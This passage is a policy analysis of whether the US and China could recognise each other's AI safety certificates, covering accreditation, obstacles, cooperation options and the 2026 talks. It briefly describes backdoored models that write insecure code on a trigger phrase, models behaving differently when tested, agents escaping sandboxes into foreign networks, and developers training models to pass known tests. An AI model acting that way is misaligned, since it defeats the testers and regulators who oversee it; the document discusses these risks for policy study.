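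Even this low figure probably overstates how much recognition there is. A country can reach tier A without recognising any foreign certificates. It needs AI-related joint investigations or similar cooperation with other countries, a ruling or decision about a foreign AI provider, and either a channel for cross-border complaints or a review of foreign services. Membership of an international accreditation arrangement counts only towards tier S, which requires all six of the indicator's conditions. A country that had joined such an arrangement but met no other condition would be in tier D.

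The authors don't combine the tiers into national scores or rankings, and they warn against reading the tiers as a judgment on any country. They describe China as continuing to develop targeted rules for generative AI services, labelling of AI-generated content, human-like interaction and AI agents. For the United States, they mention CAISI's initiative on standards for AI agents and memoranda on federal agencies' responsibilities. They also say that upper-middle-income countries, which include China, need to strengthen the broader area of governance that covers indicator 5.4. None of this suggests that either country is close to recognising the other's AI certificates.

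The accreditation arrangements in the indicator belong to two networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Their members are national accreditation bodies and have long included bodies from the US and China. Members inspect one another, so an American buyer can have some confidence in a laboratory that a Chinese member has accredited.

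This helps show that a laboratory is competent, but only for tests with an agreed method. An accreditor can check whether a laboratory measures radio interference correctly because engineers agree on how to measure it, but they don't yet agree on how to measure whether an AI agent would escape human control. Membership also doesn't oblige a regulator to accept anyone's results, and the Federal Communications Commission has rejected accredited Chinese laboratories because of their owners.

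### Which obstacles could be removed

The table ranks the obstacles from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

| Obstacle | What could remove it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Results that aren't comparable | Mostly technique | Fix the prompts, tools, budgets and number of attempts, and run trial tests on the same models |
| Too few competent testers | Technique and money | Train specialists and accredit laboratories once the tests have settled |
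| No shared standard | Technique, then politics | Write narrow tests for cyber and biological dangers and leave political content to each country |
| No power to accept a foreign certificate | Law | Add a clause to a future American statute and amend the Chinese Measures |
| Weak checks after approval | Law and politics | Require each government to report faults and explain suspensions |
| Testers who aren't independent | Politics | Separate certification from the NSA, the White House and China's speech regulator |
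| Access to closed models | Politics, with some technical help | Let foreign testers in under strict controls |
| Fear of hidden behaviour | Politics | Improve relations enough for each government to accept a risk that no test can exclude |

Making test results comparable comes first because laboratories could start on it without a treaty or a new law. The World Internet Conference recommends a similar order, starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations and gradually exploring recognition of results. The legal changes rank in the middle because they are simple to draft, but Congress won't pass the US changes while most members distrust Chinese testing.

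Technical methods could make access somewhat less dangerous. The World Internet Conference suggests exploring privacy-preserving audits, which would let a tester check facts about a model without seeing everything in it, and hardware attestation, in which a chip confirms what is running on it. These methods might eventually reassure Anthropic that a Chinese tester had not copied Claude. But they wouldn't stop the tester from learning how to attack it, since that is part of the purpose of a cyber test.

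Fear of hidden behaviour can lead officials to reject a certificate even if all the other conditions hold. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when it sees a particular phrase. Testers can find such a trigger with luck, but they can't prove that none exists. American officials who take this possibility seriously will keep even certified Chinese models out of sensitive systems, and Chinese officials have the same reason to keep American models out of theirs.

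## Arrangements that stop short of mutual recognition

The United States and China could work together on AI testing even if neither accepted the other's certificates. The table lists seven ways to do so, starting with the one that needs the least trust.

| Arrangement | What the countries exchange | What stays secret | Effect on matching or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms for risks | Definitions | Models, tests and results | Helps China aim its tests at the same dangers |
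| Exchange of test methods | Procedures for testing a kind of danger | Exact questions, results and models | Makes a matching regime cheaper to build |
| Incident alerts | A few facts about one event | The model, and often the cause | Little at first, but any later reliance would need them |
| Parallel tests of one open-weight model | Scores, and enough detail to explain differences | Exact questions | Shows which foreign results a regulator could use |
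| Joint testing | Questions and the model's answers | Each country's other tests | Could let a regulator accept results that it helped to produce |
| A certifier in a third country | Certificates and summaries | Weights and questions, which only the certifier sees | Both countries rely on the certifier instead of each other |
| An international body that certifies countries | Laws, and evidence that regulators enforce them | Models and trade secrets | Rewards matching, and needs no reliance on the other country's certificates |

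### Common terms and test methods

An American official might use "loss of control" for a model that copies itself to an outside server, while a Chinese official might use it for a shopping agent that spends a customer's money without asking. The two officials could sign a joint statement against loss of control and mean different things by it.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks without sharing their models' parameters. That avoids the worst of the espionage risk, because a definition reveals nothing about how Claude or Qwen works. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests TC260's safety framework as a starting text, which it describes as the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

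The objection to Liu's proposal is that agreeing on definitions settles very little. The two countries could agree on what a dangerous cyber capability is, but the American threshold for one would still be classified. TC260 also counts foreign export controls among AI's safety risks, so adopting its whole list would bring chips into the discussion. The proposal also only postpones a dispute about access. According to the Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and people in Washington can easily read that argument as a request for sensitive technology.

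A Chinese regulator would learn more from test methods. At a Brookings Institution event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks and how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how to build sandboxes that models can't escape. Each country has a selfish reason to share the answer, since a model that escapes from a badly built sandbox in one country could end up in the other's networks.

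Nuclear risks may be a fairly safe subject to start with. Since April 2024, American national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret environment. The US government and Anthropic also developed filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and other American developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. The Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction could be the easiest early topic, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants them to spread. It considers cyberattacks much more sensitive, given recent revelations of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

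If the countries share their test methods, a developer could learn how a test works and train a model to pass it, and someone who wants to increase a model's hacking ability could use a test that measures it. The countries could share only the general procedure, but then a foreign laboratory might not learn enough to reproduce the test.

### Incident alerts

Chinese officials might receive an alert that an American company's AI agents had broken out of a test and could be inside Chinese networks. Without the alert, they might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

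The investor Stephen Wu told the same reporters that the real questions were what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. An incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start before all of this is settled, with what he calls "selective sharing". The countries would first exchange limited information, including about incidents that are already public, and share more over time.

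A government that had ordered an attack could use the alert channel to blame a runaway agent, and the other government would still have to investigate. But a warning that needs checking is better than no warning, and the channel would cost very little. It would also give Chinese officials a better record of the harm AI does in China.

### Parallel and joint tests

Because Kimi's weights are public, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each download and test it without trusting the other. Comparing their results would require some trust, because the laboratories would have to tell each other how they ran the tests.

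The Americans have already tested Kimi K3, so half the work is done. A Chinese laboratory would have to test the same model for the same dangers and publish the results in a comparable form. Both sides could also test an open-weight model from Nvidia or Meta, so that the exercise didn't seem to single out Chinese products. If their results agreed on biological risks but not on hacking, a regulator would know which foreign results it might use and which tests to repeat.

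Success with Kimi would show that the laboratories were competent, but it would provide little evidence of whether China could trust an American certificate for a closed model such as Claude.

In a joint test, both teams would use the same questions and see the same answers, so they would have less to disagree about afterwards. It isn't obvious which Chinese organization would take part. CnAISDA does not run tests itself, although several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which restricts what American suppliers may send it. The Asia Society says this would make the academy's participation awkward.

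The two teams in a joint cyber test could choose an old model that few people still use, so that neither team learns useful attacks. However, some attacks that work on old models also work on newer ones.

### A certifier in a third country

A laboratory in Singapore could test both Claude and Qwen and send the US and Chinese governments a certificate with a short summary. Anthropic would not have to open its model to a Chinese laboratory, and Alibaba would not have to send unpublished weights to an American one.

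*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that accredited third parties can give regulators in very different countries confidence in each other's oversight, and that certification offers regulators "political cover". A Chinese official would need such cover to allow an American model into China. The paper adds that the international accreditation networks, the IAF and ILAC, would first have to extend their work to AI.

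The certifier would hold secrets from both countries, making it an attractive target for spies from each. It would need advanced chips, so Washington could put pressure on it. Britain has more experienced testers than most countries, but Beijing would probably not consider them neutral, since they tested Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans.

A certifier in a neutral country such as Singapore would also face the limits of the tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet serve as certification, because they don't give confident assurance that a system is safe. Testers can say more about weak models than about strong ones. A model that can't answer difficult biology questions probably can't help anyone make a pathogen, but the test doesn't show whether a model that can answer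 them could help a non-expert do so. A Singaporean certificate would therefore be most convincing for weak models, which raise the least concern.

### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each to regulate its own developers. It borrows the idea from the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes these bodies as somewhat more intrusive than a system in which countries report on themselves. Inspecting large data centres directly would be more intrusive still.

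The proposal covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems that a state builds under its own authority for the military or the intelligence services.

#### What a country would have to do

A country would have to put minimum international standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The organisation would probably look at results as well as statutes, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses 11 outcomes of a country's efforts against money laundering. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which a country would have to license:

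- *Frontier models* that take more than a certain amount of computing to train, for example 10^24 arithmetic operations. The developer would describe the training method, data and hardware to its regulator before building the model. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.
- *Companies* that use more than a certain amount of computing to train models. A licence would depend on their security and their record of following the rules.
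- *Data centres* with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They could not rent computing to unlicensed developers, and they would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

The example threshold is low. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations and President Biden's order used 10^26, which is a hundred times the example. Any such threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train equally strong models with less computing power.

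Neither the United States nor China would qualify under these standards today, because neither licenses the training of frontier models.

#### How trade restrictions would enforce it

Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, along with other goods whose supply chains involve AI from those countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to uncertified countries. If Brazil lost its certificate, companies in member countries could not sell an app built on a Brazilian model, and Nvidia could not ship its best chips to São Paulo. Exporting countries could still refuse to send chips to a certified country for other reasons.

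In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each hopes another will take on the burden. Under this rule, the punishment would happen unless governments acted to prevent it.

National regulators would inspect their own companies, so OpenAI would never have to show a model to a Chinese inspector. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. Some secrets might still leak, because writing a good standard can require knowledge of the newest training methods. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, but admit that this might be less persuasive.

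#### If the United States or China stayed out

The paper concedes that the stronger version is fragile. If a key country left, others might follow until only the weaker version survived, or nothing at all. According to the paper, the departure of a few important markets could be enough to cause this, and the United States and China are the two most obvious ones.

If China stayed out, members would have to ban Chinese AI and, on a strict reading, everything Chinese factories made with its help, such as a toaster designed using Qwen. Members would almost certainly limit the ban to AI products, and China would then have much less to lose by staying out. Customs officers couldn't stop people from downloading Chinese model weights. Losing access to chips would be a weak threat too, since the United States already denies China the most advanced ones. China is also building its own group, the World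 Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up the leading American models and would have little control over the chip supply. Few governments would accept that, so the system would probably fail.

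A group of friendly countries could start certifying AI systems on its own. Trager and colleagues say such a club would be quicker to set up and its members would share more information, but other countries would be less likely to respect its standards. Beijing would also see an American-led club as containment. The club might protect its members a little, but it would give China little reason to test its AI systems.

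If the United States and China both joined, the proposal would require less of them than mutual recognition does. American officials would have to believe that the organisation had judged the Chinese regulator fairly, but they would not have to rely on any particular Chinese test. Even that is a lot to expect, given that the FAA's five-year review of its Chinese counterpart ended without an endorsement.

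### The talks from May to December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Both governments had therefore confirmed that they would talk, but only the US had said there would be a protocol.

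In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of Xi's visit to Washington. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue. It must have meant the first of this series, since officials had also met in Geneva in 2024. The same morning, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg reports both remarks, and Xi's does not confirm Trump's description of the Chinese position.

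The White House published the results of the summit on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November (the American text says "by November") and a channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. This difference suggests that a common list of risk terms may be hard to agree on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concludes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but reports that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

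In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No other official statement from the talks comes as close to certification. But this was an American expectation, and the Chinese text of September doesn't mention exchanging testing practices.

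Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks, and Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. The ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out, so it is unclear whether the two sides exchanged any testing practices.

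The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. This too is an American claim that China has confirmed only in part. Even if the claim is accurate, the agreement concerns military decisions and would not require anyone to test a commercial model.

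Also in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. His position is partly compatible with Xi's call for coordination. It seems to rule out an international organisation that certifies countries, at least while he is president, but not alerts, which his government has agreed to, or an exchange of test methods, which his Treasury secretary expects. Xi did not commit China to any test.

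Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The leaders still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, so they will have less time to discuss AI testing.

### The case against an arms-control deal

In a Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should be a regular exchange between technical experts, not a negotiation. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to work like arms control, in which each country accepts a limit because the other does.

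Under this proposal, the talks would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models. Experts could discuss how to make open models safer, but American officials should not press China to stop publishing them, because China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. The proposal's model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country's policy depended on the other's.

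James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, also rejected the arms-control comparison at the October event, according to China Daily. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such a negotiation. He has a point, since there is no agreed way to measure loss of control as inspectors can count missiles.

This approach works best where each country would test anyway. If China would test only in return for an American promise, as it might in a prisoner's dilemma, then talks that exclude promises can't help. Because the strong Chinese models that Americans use are mostly open-weight, leaving release restrictions off the agenda also removes much of what a certification system would need to settle. MacCarthy and Schonander reply, in effect, that trust has to come first, and red lines and release restrictions might follow later.

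The governments have already gone slightly further than the two authors thought realistic. In July the authors thought the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious. By the end of September the governments had agreed to set up the channel, though without publishing any red lines.

### Whether weak agencies will stall the talks

The Asia Society is more concerned about who would carry out the agreement than about its form. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are not the people who can make decisions.

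If Trump and Xi ordered an exchange of biological tests for AI models, the order might produce one good meeting and very little after it. The American testing centre could explain how it tests a model, but it has no power over releases, and other agencies would want a say in what it shared. In China, the CAC could make developers run the tests before launching a chatbot, but it would need specialists to judge the chatbots' answers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory might have those specialists, but it couldn't make DeepSeek cooperate.

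The choice of negotiators has not solved this problem. Bessent and He both come from economic policy, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a seat. The 2024 meeting in Geneva is a discouraging precedent, and accounts differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, who moved the discussion to politics and trade. The Asia Society says generalists ran the channel and both countries lacked institutions with technical skill and authority. The channel did not survive the change of American president.

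Weak agencies are a good explanation of why the talks might be slow, but strengthening them would not be enough. The FAA and its Chinese counterpart both have engineers and legal power, and the United States still hasn't certified a Chinese airliner. The Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental. The agencies may also be weak because neither government badly wants to test frontier models, since one that did could pay for more testers and give them more power.

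The agencies also matter less for the simplest arrangements. An alert channel needs a few officials who answer at any hour and can reach the right people, whereas joint testing needs laboratories, security rules and someone with the authority to act on a bad result. The talks might strengthen the agencies, because each government would have to name a counterpart for the other's testers. The Asia Society hopes China would respond by concentrating its testing in a few members of CnAISDA and giving them more authority. It suggests watching whether the Chinese delegation includes Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
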